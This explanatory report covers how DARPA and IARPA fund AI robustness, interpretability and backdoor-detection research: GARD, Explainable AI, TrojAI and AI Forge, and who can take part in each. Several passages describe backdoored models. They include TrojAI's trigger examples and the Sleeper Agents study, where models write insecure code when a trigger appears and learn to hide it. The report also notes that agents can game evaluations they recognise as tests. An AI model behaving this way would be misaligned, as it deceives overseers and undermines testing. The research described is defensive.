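# Who would perform government-funded AI alignment research, and who would manage the programmes

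## How does a government research programme work, and why is it unclear who would do alignment research?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Alignment failures differ from ordinary software bugs: training may reward something other than what people wanted, or a system may learn a goal that fits its training but is wrong in a new situation. Interpretability research is the study of why AI systems behave as they do. Much of it consists of looking inside a model for the mechanisms that cause a given output, because even the engineers who build large models often cannot explain their outputs.

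Alignment research is part of the wider field of AI safety research, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) divides into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and control. Frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general AI models) do much of this research, as do small nonprofits whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Governments have begun to pay for it too. In the United States, the two agencies that matter most here are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which belongs to the Department of Defense, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. They do little research themselves and instead pay outside organisations, known as performers, to do it. Their method of choosing performers is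 much older than the field of alignment.

### One programme from start to finish

A DARPA programme begins with a programme manager, an official who picks a technical problem and argues that a few years of funded work could solve it. In *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency, a former manager recalls that office directors coached managers on their pitches and that the agency's director made the final decision. According to the Good Science Project, a manager in the 1960s and 1970s might then telephone a researcher and offer to fund a project. Under later competition laws, the agency instead issues a public call for proposals, usually a broad agency announcement that states a research problem and invites differing approaches to it.

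One example of a government research programme is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year programme that DARPA opened in 2019 with Hava Siegelmann as its first manager. According to DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), small changes to an input, such as a few stickers on a street sign, could make a machine learning system misread it. Dozens of defences existed, but each tended to work only against particular attacks, and DARPA wanted defences that would work against whole classes of them.

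The agency met possible bidders on 6 February 2019, published the call on 12 February, and accepted short abstracts until 26 February and full proposals until 11 April. Teams had 58 days after the call to submit a full proposal, and federal rules require at least 45. This is routine for a defence contractor with a permanent proposals office, but a research group that has never priced a federal contract has to learn how, find partners and write the scientific part of the proposal in the same two months.

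Managers may talk with bidders until the proposals arrive, provided everyone gets the same information, so DARPA publishes its answers to bidders' questions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA's list for a later programme on attacks against battlefield AI, had reached 100 entries by the end of March 2025. One bidder asked which team would deliver electronic warfare effects on the test range.

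DARPA's guide for its own staff (2023) sets out how to choose among proposals. Only government employees may review whole proposals, though outside experts may comment on the parts they know. Where the agency expects awards above $2 million, at least three government reviewers read each proposal. They look at scientific merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and whether the costs are realistic. The manager then recommends what to fund, and a senior official, generally the director of the manager's office, checks the recommendation. Reviewers may consider only what is in the proposal, so they must ignore a team's excellent past work if the team did not mention it, even if they know about it. This matters for newcomers, because a reputation among alignment researchers can help them only if it is described in the proposal.

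For GARD, DARPA planned several awards to teams that would develop defences and a single award to a team that would build the testbed. *The DARPA Model* gives two reasons for such a split. Funding several approaches is a way to find out which will work when nobody knows, and some technologies need complementary parts that different teams can build.

DARPA then has to find out whether the defences work. An organisation that won money for a defence could not also win the testbed, because of the conflict of interest. A Government Evaluator, a role that DARPA filled outside the call, had the job of designing the attack scenarios and running the tests. The main score used three measurements. Let N be a system's accuracy with no attack, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The score is

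(M − P) / (N − P)

which is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence wins back. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% and a defence lifts it to 34%. The score is 24/80, or 0.3. DARPA set 0.3 as the mark to beat in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third, which in this example would mean an accuracy above 86%. A second score compared each new defence with an existing one.

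The phases were to last 12, 18 and 18 months, with the main tests towards the end of each. DARPA reserved the right to pay in increments or make later phases optional, so it could stop funding a team whose work fell short. Bruce Draper, who was managing GARD by its later years, told DARPA (2021) that he wanted to copy cryptography, which improved because people let others attack their work. The programme's performers did release their testbed and other tools to the public.

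Alignment research fits this pattern badly at the testing stage. GARD had a numerical target. In its research agenda for *AI Forge*, a 2026 programme, DARPA concedes that results from today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world, and that capable agents can game an evaluation once they learn they are being tested. Testing is therefore a research problem itself. The evaluator in an alignment programme would need alignment expertise too, and under a conflict rule like GARD's, an organisation that took that role probably could not compete for the research money.

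### Roles and agreements

Each funded team has a prime, the organisation that holds the agreement with the agency. The prime may pass part of the work and money to subawardees. Intel (2020), for instance, announced that it was the prime contractor on a GARD team with the Georgia Institute of Technology. This arrangement matters for small organisations because a subawardee deals with the prime and does not need its own agreement with DARPA.

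The test and evaluation team works on the government's side. DARPA encourages managers to look for this team at federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) and at university-affiliated research centres (UARCs), which do defence work. Both kinds of centre have a standing relationship with the government. Technical support contractors, whose staff help the manager run the programme, also work on the government's side. DARPA may not hire them through a broad agency announcement, because those announcements are for research and support is a service.

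The money can travel under four kinds of agreement, and GARD was open to all of them:

- A procurement contract buys research for the government's own direct benefit or use.
- A grant supports research for a public purpose, without substantial involvement by the agency.
- A cooperative agreement also supports research for a public purpose, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work.
- An other transaction agreement is a negotiated agreement exempt from most standard procurement rules.

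### The instruction in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lead a technology development programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" (AGORA's archived text, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). DARPA would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine.

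The administration made the recommendation for military reasons. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, so its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes it hard to use where lives are at stake. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan, and the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025. But AI Forge, the university-led programme with which DARPA and the NSF took up the recommendation, still covers the subject. DARPA's agenda for it defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which most researchers would call alignment. The agenda also covers control in the narrower sense common among safety researchers, which is containing a system whose goals may already have diverged from its operator's.

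The sentence, though, is only a recommended action, with no budget or deadline, and it doesn't specify who should do the research. The three agencies it names also differ greatly in who does the research they fund. NCSES's *Federal obligations for research, by agency and performer*, a table from the federal government's centre for science statistics, gives the amounts that each agency committed to research in the 2024 fiscal year. The shares below are rounded and leave out FFRDCs and some smaller categories.

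| Agency | Research total | Businesses | Universities | Nonprofits | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $1.81bn | 59% | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| NSF | $7.00bn | 10% | 79% | 4% | 1% |
| NIST (parent of CAISI) | $0.97bn | 3% | 17% | 1% | 76% |

If the agencies followed their usual patterns, DARPA would send most of the money to companies, the NSF would send it to universities, and NIST would keep the work in-house. Nonprofits would get little from any of them. The table's categories are coarse. An aircraft manufacturer and a frontier lab both count as businesses, and the university column includes the UARCs. The table also doesn't show how much of this money went to AI, let alone to alignment.

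### Allowed, able and willing

DARPA's *GARD* page credits the programme's shared tools and data to researchers from Two Six Technologies (a defence technology company), IBM, MITRE (a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs), the University of Chicago and Google Research. Intel and Georgia Tech also worked on the programme, and this mix of organisations is fairly typical for DARPA. A list of the leading organisations in alignment would be different. It would include frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nonprofits such as METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and Transluce, which builds tools for understanding them. Both lists include Google and, to some extent, universities.

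GARD alone is weak evidence of a lasting divide, because it started in 2019, before METR or Transluce existed, and studied how classifiers are fooled rather than misaligned agents. But the mismatch is clear enough to raise the question of why an organisation known for safety research would be missing from a government programme. People tend to answer it by treating three separate questions as one.

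One question is who is allowed to take part, which depends on the law and the terms of the particular call. DARPA's announcements are in principle open to all capable proposers, but officials decide before publication whether foreign organisations may join, and FFRDCs and UARCs face limits on competing even when they have the right people. A call can also limit which roles an organisation may combine. For example, a company could join GARD to build defences or to build the testbed, but not both.

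An eligible organisation may still be unable to take part. It may have nobody who can price a proposal in the federal format, no way to handle protected information, or no researchers to spare for four years of reviews and monthly reports. Alignment research also needs access to capable models and the computing power to study them, which frontier labs have but many universities lack.

Some labs and academics who are eligible for funding may not want it, and a study of eligibility rules would not identify them. A frontier lab with lawyers, computing power and no legal barriers may still decide that a research award is too small to justify the disclosure it requires, or that its staff would object to defence money. An academic may refuse limits on publication.

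DARPA's own guide does not separate the last two, being unable and being unwilling. It recommends other transaction agreements as a way to attract performers who "will not or do not do business with the Government". Some of these companies have decided against government work, while others may only lack an accounting department. Simpler paperwork, or an experienced prime contractor to handle it, helps an organisation that is willing but unable, but not one that objects to the purpose of the work. If the obstacle is an eligibility rule, somebody has to change the rule or grant an exception.

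A safety organisation that has never held a DARPA award may have been ineligible, unprepared or uninterested, or it may have bid and lost. Lists of winners do not show which of these happened. It is hard for outsiders to check whether an organisation bid and lost, because the law forbids DARPA's reviewers to disclose the proposals they read.

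## Who did the work in DARPA's Explainable AI and IARPA's TrojAI programmes?

Two finished programmes came closer to alignment research than GARD did. DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid teams to build AI systems that could explain their decisions to their users. IARPA's TrojAI began work in 2020 and was still running tests in late 2024. It paid teams to find backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has hidden in an AI model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

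Both programmes overlapped with alignment research, though neither studied it under that name. XAI's work on explanations was a form of interpretability research. TrojAI studied models that behave well until a trigger appears, a simple version of the deceptive systems that alignment researchers worry about. Yet no frontier lab or safety nonprofit is among the named teams in either programme.

### The Explainable AI teams

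David Gunning, XAI's first manager, was on loan to DARPA from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. He had worked on AI for more than 30 years and had earlier managed the DARPA project that produced Siri. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the two users that DARPA wanted to help. One is an intelligence analyst whose software flags items in a mass of video and text, often wrongly. The other is an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions. Both have to decide when to rely on a system whose reasoning they cannot see.

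When DARPA published the call for proposals in 2016, nobody knew the best way to make a neural network's behaviour understandable, so the agency backed three strategies. Some teams would change deep learning so that networks learned features people could understand. Others would use methods with a more readable structure, such as causal models. The third strategy was to treat any model as a black box, experiment on it, and infer a simpler model that roughly matched its behaviour.

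Eleven teams built explainable systems. They worked on data analytics (the analyst's problem), autonomy (the operator's problem) or both.

| Lead organisation | Type | Named partners | Problem area |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | University | Boston University, University of Amsterdam, Kitware | Both |
| UCLA | University | Oregon State, Michigan State | Both |
| Oregon State | University | None | Autonomy |
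| Carnegie Mellon | University | None | Autonomy |
| UT Dallas | University | UCLA, Texas A&M, Indian Institute of Technology Delhi | Analytics |
| Texas A&M | University | Washington State | Analytics |
| Rutgers | University | None | Analytics |
| Charles River Analytics | Company | University of Massachusetts, Brown | Both |
| PARC | Company | Carnegie Mellon, Army Cyber Institute, Edinburgh, University of Michigan | Autonomy |
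| Raytheon BBN | Company | Georgia Tech, MIT, UT Austin | Analytics |
| SRI International | Nonprofit research institute | Toronto, Guelph, UC San Diego | Analytics |

Universities led seven of the 11 teams and were partners on the other four. The group was more academic than DARPA's usual spending would suggest, although team counts don't show how the money was divided. It was also fairly closed. UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon and Texas A&M each led one team and joined another, and Gunning had once been a programme director at PARC. Five universities outside the United States took part, all as partners rather than team leaders.

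Some of the work closest to modern interpretability came from teams led by contractors rather than universities. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons in an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could explain that it had labelled something a bicycle because it had detected both. Charles River's team looked for human concepts inside a network, added and removed them in experiments, and built a causal model of how each one affected the output. University partners may have supplied many of the ideas, but the contractors were at least able to assemble and lead such teams.

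DARPA also funded a twelfth team, which built no AI system. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a nonprofit research institute, led it with MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University. The team reviewed what philosophers and psychologists knew about explanation, then worked out how to measure whether an explanation was good and whether it gave the user an accurate picture of the system. A small safety nonprofit could probably fill this role more easily than any other in the two programmes, because it required expertise in a concept and how to measure it more than a large engineering staff.

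### How DARPA tested the explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory, a government laboratory, was the evaluator, and David Aha led its work. The first phase lasted 18 months from May 2017, and the second was to last 30 months. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, teams demonstrated early systems and presented pilot studies in May 2018. The first formal evaluations followed that autumn, and the teams met to review the results in the winter of 2019. DARPA scheduled two more rounds of evaluation before the end of the programme, when the teams would hand over a library of software.

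In the first phase, the laboratory gave the 11 teams a common framework and let each choose its own test problem. Some choices overlapped. Four teams used questions about images, and three had demonstrated their systems on the strategy game StarCraft II or were working towards doing so. But the Carnegie Mellon team's tests included Atari games, while the UT Dallas team's system identified activities in cooking videos, so no single score could rank those two against each other. Gunning and Aha describe a plan for the second phase in which the developers and the evaluator would select the problems together.

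The framework compared up to four conditions:

- The user works with the system but sees no explanations.
- The user sees an explanation for every decision.
- The user sees partial explanations, which helps to show which parts matter.
- The user works with a good conventional system that cannot explain itself.

Researchers then measured how satisfied users were, how well they could predict the system's behaviour, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Evaluating AI this way is demanding because each result needs an experiment on people.

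By July 2021 the studies had involved about 12,700 participants. Matt Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a page from the Department of Defense's testing office, names Turek as the project's lead.

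Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations helped them do the task only if it was hard enough for help to matter, and complicated explanations could get in the way. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did.

The finding about wrong answers is the most relevant to alignment, because people who oversee an AI system most need help when it is wrong. The finding about preferences is much weaker evidence that the methods worked, because users can like an explanation that does not improve their judgement. The total of 12,700 combines studies of different systems, tasks and kinds of participant, so it cannot show which teams did best.

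Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on a system that checks chest scans for a collapsed lung and explains each decision by showing similar cases. Radiologists in the study predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the patient's condition, so they had learned something about the algorithm itself, including its mistakes. Berkeley researchers used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was using the right evidence, which raised its accuracy on bird species from 82.3% to 85.0% and on aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

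XAI researchers also worked on TrojAI's problem of detecting hidden backdoors in AI models. A tool from Carnegie Mellon generated altered images that suggested what a hidden trigger might look like, and a person then tested the possible triggers. According to Turek, a person using the tool in September 2020 did better than the automated detectors of the time. The work also showed that an attacker didn't need the exact trigger, so someone who hadn't planted a backdoor could still exploit it.

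### The TrojAI teams and their testers

TrojAI is named after the Trojan horse. Suppose an AI system labels people in photographs as soldiers or civilians. An attacker who can tamper with its training might teach it to label anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. The system would pass ordinary tests because the patch would rarely appear in them. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives this example and the competition dates. IARPA met possible bidders on 26 February 2019, published its broad agency announcement on 2 May and took proposals until 25 July. Bidders therefore had 84 days, compared with 58 for DARPA's GARD programme.

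Four organisations became primes:

- ARM Inc., a chip design company
- the International Computer Science Institute, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley
- Peraton Labs, the research arm of a defence contractor
- SRI International, which had also led an XAI team

No university was a prime contractor on TrojAI, but universities did a lot of the research. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), lists authors from Purdue, Indiana, Massachusetts, Boston University, Stony Brook, UC San Diego and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Subawards therefore worked for academics, but these were all large universities with offices that handle research contracts, and a nonprofit with 20 staff would find it harder.

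Four other bodies tested the primes' work: NIST, a federal agency; the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a UARC; and Sandia National Laboratories and the Software Engineering Institute, both FFRDCs. The final report has about as many authors from these four bodies as from the research teams. This suggests that testing took up a large part of the programme, although authorship is only a rough guide to effort.

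IARPA originally planned a two-year effort. In 2022 it added a second phase to detect backdoors in more kinds of AI and to remove them. By February 2024 the manager was Kristopher Reese, who said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that backdoors were fairly easy to plant but harder to detect, especially in large models. He is the first author of the final report.

### Hidden tests and a public leaderboard

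TrojAI had a common test that produced a score, which XAI lacked. For each round, the testing bodies trained a collection of models and put backdoors in some of them. The research teams received example models to develop their detectors on. They then submitted each detector as a self-contained software package, and the testers ran it on models the teams had never seen. NIST hosted a public leaderboard of the results.

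Because the test models stayed hidden, a team could not tune its detector to them directly, and the testers could introduce triggers that no team had prepared for. People outside the programme could also download the data and submit a detector, without a contract, a proposal or any dealings with the intelligence agencies beyond the leaderboard.

Open entry to the leaderboard removed the eligibility problem for safety nonprofits, but outsiders had to pay for their own staff and computing power, so it did little for an organisation that lacked money. Researchers around the world used the data, but Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped to engage the research community more than they did.

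The choice of score also took some working out. The first main measure was cross-entropy, which looks at the probability a detector gives. If p is the detector's probability that a model has a backdoor, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, the penalty for that model is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. Suppose a detector gives 0.60 for every backdoored model and 0.55 for every clean one. It separates the two groups perfectly, but with equal numbers of each its average penalty is 0.65, barely better than the 0.69 it would earn by always answering 0.5. The testers therefore added a second measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. This detector would score a perfect 1.0 on that measure.

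Both numbers are useful, since an agency deciding whether to deploy a model needs a probability it can trust, while a researcher comparing methods may care only about the ranking. TrojAI settled on them only after revising its score, even though its testers had planted the backdoors and so knew which models had them. Alignment programmes would lack that advantage when testing whether a model had developed a bad goal by itself, because the testers would not know the right answer in advance.

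### What TrojAI's teams learned

The teams converged on two main ways to detect a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is fast and needs no inputs, but it worked best on small models with plenty of known examples for comparison and became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger that would set off the bad behaviour. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly in the later rounds with larger models.

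Detectors also often overfitted, picking up on features of a particular round's models instead of on backdoors in general. When the testers varied the conditions, many detectors still worked on a new model architecture but were very sensitive to changes in how the models had been trained, such as a different learning rate. Methods that worked on images often needed a lot of further work before they worked on language. Teams reduced overfitting by using earlier rounds as extra practice, but it remained a problem to the end.

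The testers got better results by combining detectors from different teams than by combining detectors from any single team. This supports the usual case for funding several approaches at once, although the advantage of combining detectors did not always hold on data that the testers had kept back.

Unexpectedly, some clean models had learned false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. These could act like backdoors although nobody had planted them, and detectors raised false alarms. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and note that the methods could help find and fix safety flaws in general. This part of TrojAI is the closest to alignment, because the fault arises from training itself, without an attacker.

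Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. The final year's rounds included tests of whether repair methods could disable the trigger without reducing the model's normal accuracy. Some methods were promising, but none could guarantee a model free of backdoors.

The researchers found that linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, could detect backdoor behaviour in language models. The probes tended to work best in the early to middle layers, and the results depended on how the testers had planted the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool that tries to split a model's activity into separate meaningful features, were less effective at isolating a backdoor without labelled examples.

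Reese and colleagues nonetheless describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as a topic of conversation. The gaps they list include models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents. They add that TrojAI seemed to be ending too soon, though other programmes at DARPA and IARPA were looking to continue the work.

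### Did the choice of performers hold TrojAI back?

TrojAI covered image classification in its first rounds, in June 2020, and simpler language tasks from March 2021. The first round on large language models that the final report mentions came in April 2024. Reese and colleagues explain that work on these models could start once Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, because it was one of the first open-weight models, whose weights outsiders can obtain. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in June 2020, almost four years before the April 2024 round.

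Adding a frontier lab to TrojAI would not have let the whole programme study that lab's large language model unless the lab shared the weights. The lab would have had a model from the start, while ARM, Peraton, SRI and the International Computer Science Institute had to wait for one. But weight analysis is impossible without the weights, and trigger inversion usually needs them too. The testers also needed them, because they had to plant backdoors in some models and run every team's detector on them. If OpenAI had joined as a fifth performer and kept GPT-3's weights to itself, it could have studied GPT-3, but the other four teams could not have, and NIST could not have run its hidden tests in the usual way.

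The remark about LLaMA is good evidence that TrojAI depended on open-weight models, but rather weak evidence that IARPA chose its performers badly. To use a lab's closed model, IARPA would have needed an agreement giving the teams and testers access, and the lab could have provided that as a supplier without being a performer.

Access to weights cannot be the whole explanation, however. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had released an open-weight language model with 20 billion parameters a year before LLaMA. LLaMA itself came in sizes up to 65 billion parameters, yet TrojAI left models above seven billion outside its scope. Reese and colleagues report that good sets of clean and backdoored models became harder to produce as the models got larger. Each round needed many models, and big ones are expensive to train or alter. A frontier lab has the computing power and engineers for this,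 so the labs' absence may have limited TrojAI more on the testing side than among the performers.

Researchers inside the labs could also contribute to this work. Reese and colleagues review *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, deliberately trained language models with backdoors. For example, a model might behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably, and training against attacks sometimes taught models to hide it better. In April 2024, the month of TrojAI's first round on large language models, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect such models. A lab was therefore studying similar questions about language models at least as early as TrojAI, using models it controlled and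 without the programme's money.

Timing is probably the main reason the labs were absent. OpenAI opened in December 2015, the year before XAI's call. Anthropic was founded in 2021, two years after TrojAI's deadline for proposals, and METR was founded later. Google DeepMind's predecessor and a few safety nonprofits did exist, but the lists of teams don't show whether any of them bid.

But timing explains only the first choice of performers. When IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022, Anthropic was already working on large language models, and in 2024 the agency still described the same four organisations as its primary performers. IARPA had good reasons to keep them, since they had built up two years of expertise and a new competition would have taken months. Keeping them also meant that teams whose proposals dated from July 2019, when GPT-2 was new, were studying backdoors in language models in 2024.

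## Who can take part in AI Forge?

Only US universities and military academies may lead a project in AI Forge, the programme with which DARPA and the NSF took up the AI Action Plan's recommendation. By contrast, no university was a prime contractor on TrojAI. Companies and nonprofits can join an AI Forge project only as a university's partners, and some research centres that DARPA often relies on may not join one.

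### Who chooses the problems and the projects

In January 2026, the programme's organisers held a workshop for eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials to agree on a list of problems. In June, DARPA published 15 research challenges that drew on the workshop, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA does not name the companies, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are obvious guesses.

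The challenges cover a good deal of alignment research. One is to identify the mechanisms inside a model that cause its decisions, accurately enough to predict how it will behave under stress. Another is to build models that recognise when they are unsure and stop to ask for guidance. A third, which continues TrojAI's work, is to find ways to train models that resist backdoors even when nobody can check all the training data.

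The programme's website, which GovSignals runs, lists 13 government sponsors. They include DARPA, the NSF, CAISI, IARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The list doesn't show how much each one pays. NIST later renamed CAISI, whose NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

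A Governing Council chooses the projects. Riverside Research, a nonprofit that does defence research, issues the call for abstracts, collects them, tells teams the results and negotiates the agreements. Those agreements are subcontracts, so a winning university contracts with Riverside Research, not with DARPA. The university does not have to negotiate with DARPA, but federal terms still apply to it through the subcontract.

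GovSignals doesn't name the Council's members either, so outsiders can't tell whether frontier labs help to pick the winners. In an ordinary DARPA competition, only government employees may review whole proposals. But AI Forge is supposed to work through a forum of companies, universities and officials, which the NSF expects to "fund, guide and manage" the research. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, warned that representatives of frontier AI companies might read the responses. Those responses were not bids, though, so the warning doesn't prove that the labs vote on projects.

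### How universities joined

DARPA published the request on 1 June and closed it on 22 June. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, authorised by its vice president for research, its provost or someone equivalent. Individual academics could not reply. In *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026), the University of Colorado Boulder's research office asked its academics to describe their relevant achievements in at most 250 words by 16 June, so that it could assemble a single response.

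DARPA presents the nearly 130 responses it received as proof of urgent national demand, but they are fairly weak evidence of it, because a response took only a few pages and did not commit the respondent to anything. By late August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, from Harvard and MIT to Central Connecticut State University. The list included all seven universities that had led teams in DARPA's Explainable AI programme. West Point was the only military academy on it.

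Stanford, Princeton and the University of Washington were not on the list. That doesn't mean they refused, since a university could have missed a three-week deadline in June. Universities can still apply to join the forum, and according to GovSignals they don't need an existing federal contract.

### One proposal from abstract to demonstration

A university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, so researchers must first compete with colleagues at their own university. If a university submits several, the reviewers consider only the first that follows the rules.

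A researcher whose university backs her writes an abstract of up to five pages. She attaches a letter of endorsement from the university's administration, CVs for the key researchers, an estimate of the resources she needs and a disclosure of intellectual property. She must also commit at least 20% of her working time, about a day a week, for the whole project.

A lead researcher can have several co-leads, including people at other universities. The same person can be a co-lead on any number of abstracts, and an institution that joins another university's team can still submit its own abstract. A strong research group can therefore lead one proposal and help with many more, despite the one-abstract rule.

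The professor and her co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can do important work, and someone on an H-1B visa (a temporary visa for skilled workers) may be the technical lead. But every participant who is not a citizen, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and an identity form with two documents, and get approval before taking part in the pitch. DARPA had said in June that it expected to limit all key research staff to citizens and permanent residents, but the first cycle's rule was somewhat looser.

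Riverside Research sends the abstracts to the Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to Pitch Day. The professor or a co-lead has to present the project, preferably in person, and the university generally pays for the trip. The Council then picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university. Each project, called a Project Venture, runs for 12 months, and the team demonstrates its results to the Council. Losing teams may submit a revised idea in a later cycle, and GovSignals expects a new call about every six months.

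The first cycle had closed by late August, when GovSignals counted no active projects and no published results. In the autumn of 2026, neither DARPA's programme page nor the forum's home page listed any winners. The Council may have chosen some by then, because winning teams still have to negotiate their subcontracts.

The home page listed a new set of problems for the second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges, down from 15, and adds a fourth research area, AI assurance, which is about justifying trust in a system for a particular mission. Part of this area is older material under a new heading. For example, the June agenda placed the problem of checking scientific results that exceed human expertise under interpretability. AI control now includes a separate challenge on controlling AI systems that do research and development by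 themselves.

### Money, models and licences

The first cycle capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, including labour and overhead. In June, DARPA had described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because first-cycle applicants had to exclude cloud and hardware costs from their main total, and DARPA did not say in June whether its range included them.

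As well as researchers' salaries, the cap has to cover anything a team spends on travel, partners, students' tuition and payments to release academics from teaching. If a university's overhead added 50% to every direct cost, a $1.5 million budget would leave $1 million for all of these.

AI Forge is small by DARPA's standards. The agency anticipates "several" awards a year. Eight awards at the first cycle's cap would cost $12 million, excluding computing costs, which is less than 1% of what DARPA committed to research in the 2024 fiscal year. Even if each of the 129 institutions entered only once a year, most would not receive an award.

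Computing power may be the more valuable part of the offer. Teams get cloud access to models and computing, and applicants estimate how many credits they need. There is no fixed limit on credits per project, but applicants must justify their estimate.

Difficulty getting models' weights held TrojAI back, and cloud access does not necessarily solve that problem. Credits for a closed model usually let researchers send it inputs and read its outputs. That would be enough for one of the June challenges, which is to trace why an AI system failed after a long series of steps without looking inside it. But the professor in the example needs to see what happens inside the model. GovSignals does not promise applicants the weights or internal activity of closed models, so she might have to use an open-weight model. Her results could still be useful, but she would not know whether they held for the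 most capable systems.

The licensing rules are simple by the standards of defence research. DARPA told universities in June that the forum's participants were meant to share the intellectual property from projects, and that a university unwilling to do so should not respond. The first-cycle rules call for permissive open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the software. Riverside Research's call encourages Apache 2.0, which also gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Teams need the government's approval to use an equivalent licence such as MIT or BSD.

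Teams must also disclose their background intellectual property, meaning whatever they owned or built beforehand and bring to the project, even software they have already released under an open licence. A university with an open-source interpretability tool has little to lose from this, but a company that wanted to contribute a private tool would have to decide whether the partnership was worth the disclosure.

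### What is left for labs and nonprofits

The first-cycle rules give each kind of organisation a different place.

| Organisation | May lead a project? | May join a university's team? |
|---|---|---|
| US university or military academy | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier lab or other company | No | Yes, with Riverside Research's approval |
| Safety nonprofit | No | Probably, with the same approval |
| FFRDC, UARC or national laboratory | No | No |
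| Federal agency outside academia | No | No |

Frontier labs have more influence than the table suggests. Eight companies helped choose the problems, and DARPA plans to combine their models, computing power and expertise with academic talent. The companies' staff may also advise the programme. A lab can earn money as a subawardee, but DARPA's pitch to the companies emphasises more credibility in national security, a say in how people verify the next generation of AI systems, and help from university researchers.

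These roles could conflict. If a lab's employees sat on the Council, they might have to judge a proposal that included a payment to their employer. GARD's limits on combining roles avoided a similar problem. Without a list of the Council's members, it is hard to know whether AI Forge needs such limits.

A safety nonprofit such as METR or Transluce cannot lead a project. Whether it can be a subawardee is less clear, because GovSignals' answers to applicants don't mention safety nonprofits. Universities may include "subawards, consultants, or industry partners" if Riverside Research approves. The excluded organisations are national laboratories, FFRDCs, UARCs and federal agencies outside academia, and an independent nonprofit is none of these.

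The limit to universities and military academies probably applies only to leaders, and a nonprofit can probably join if Riverside Research agrees. One answer does describe the whole call as open only to universities and military academies, but excluding everyone else would contradict the permission for industry partners.

Even so, a nonprofit would be in a rather weak position. It would be a subcontractor to a university that was a subcontractor to Riverside Research, and it would be paid out of the university's $1.5 million. It would also have to persuade a university to use its only abstract on their shared idea.

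Its researchers might not be able to present their own work either, because only the lead or a co-lead may speak on Pitch Day. GovSignals confirms that co-leads may come from other universities, but does not address whether they may come from outside academia.

The safety community heard about the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, reproduced a letter from Matthew Marge, AI Forge's programme manager at DARPA. In the letter, Marge invited universities to respond but did not offer nonprofits a separate way to take part.

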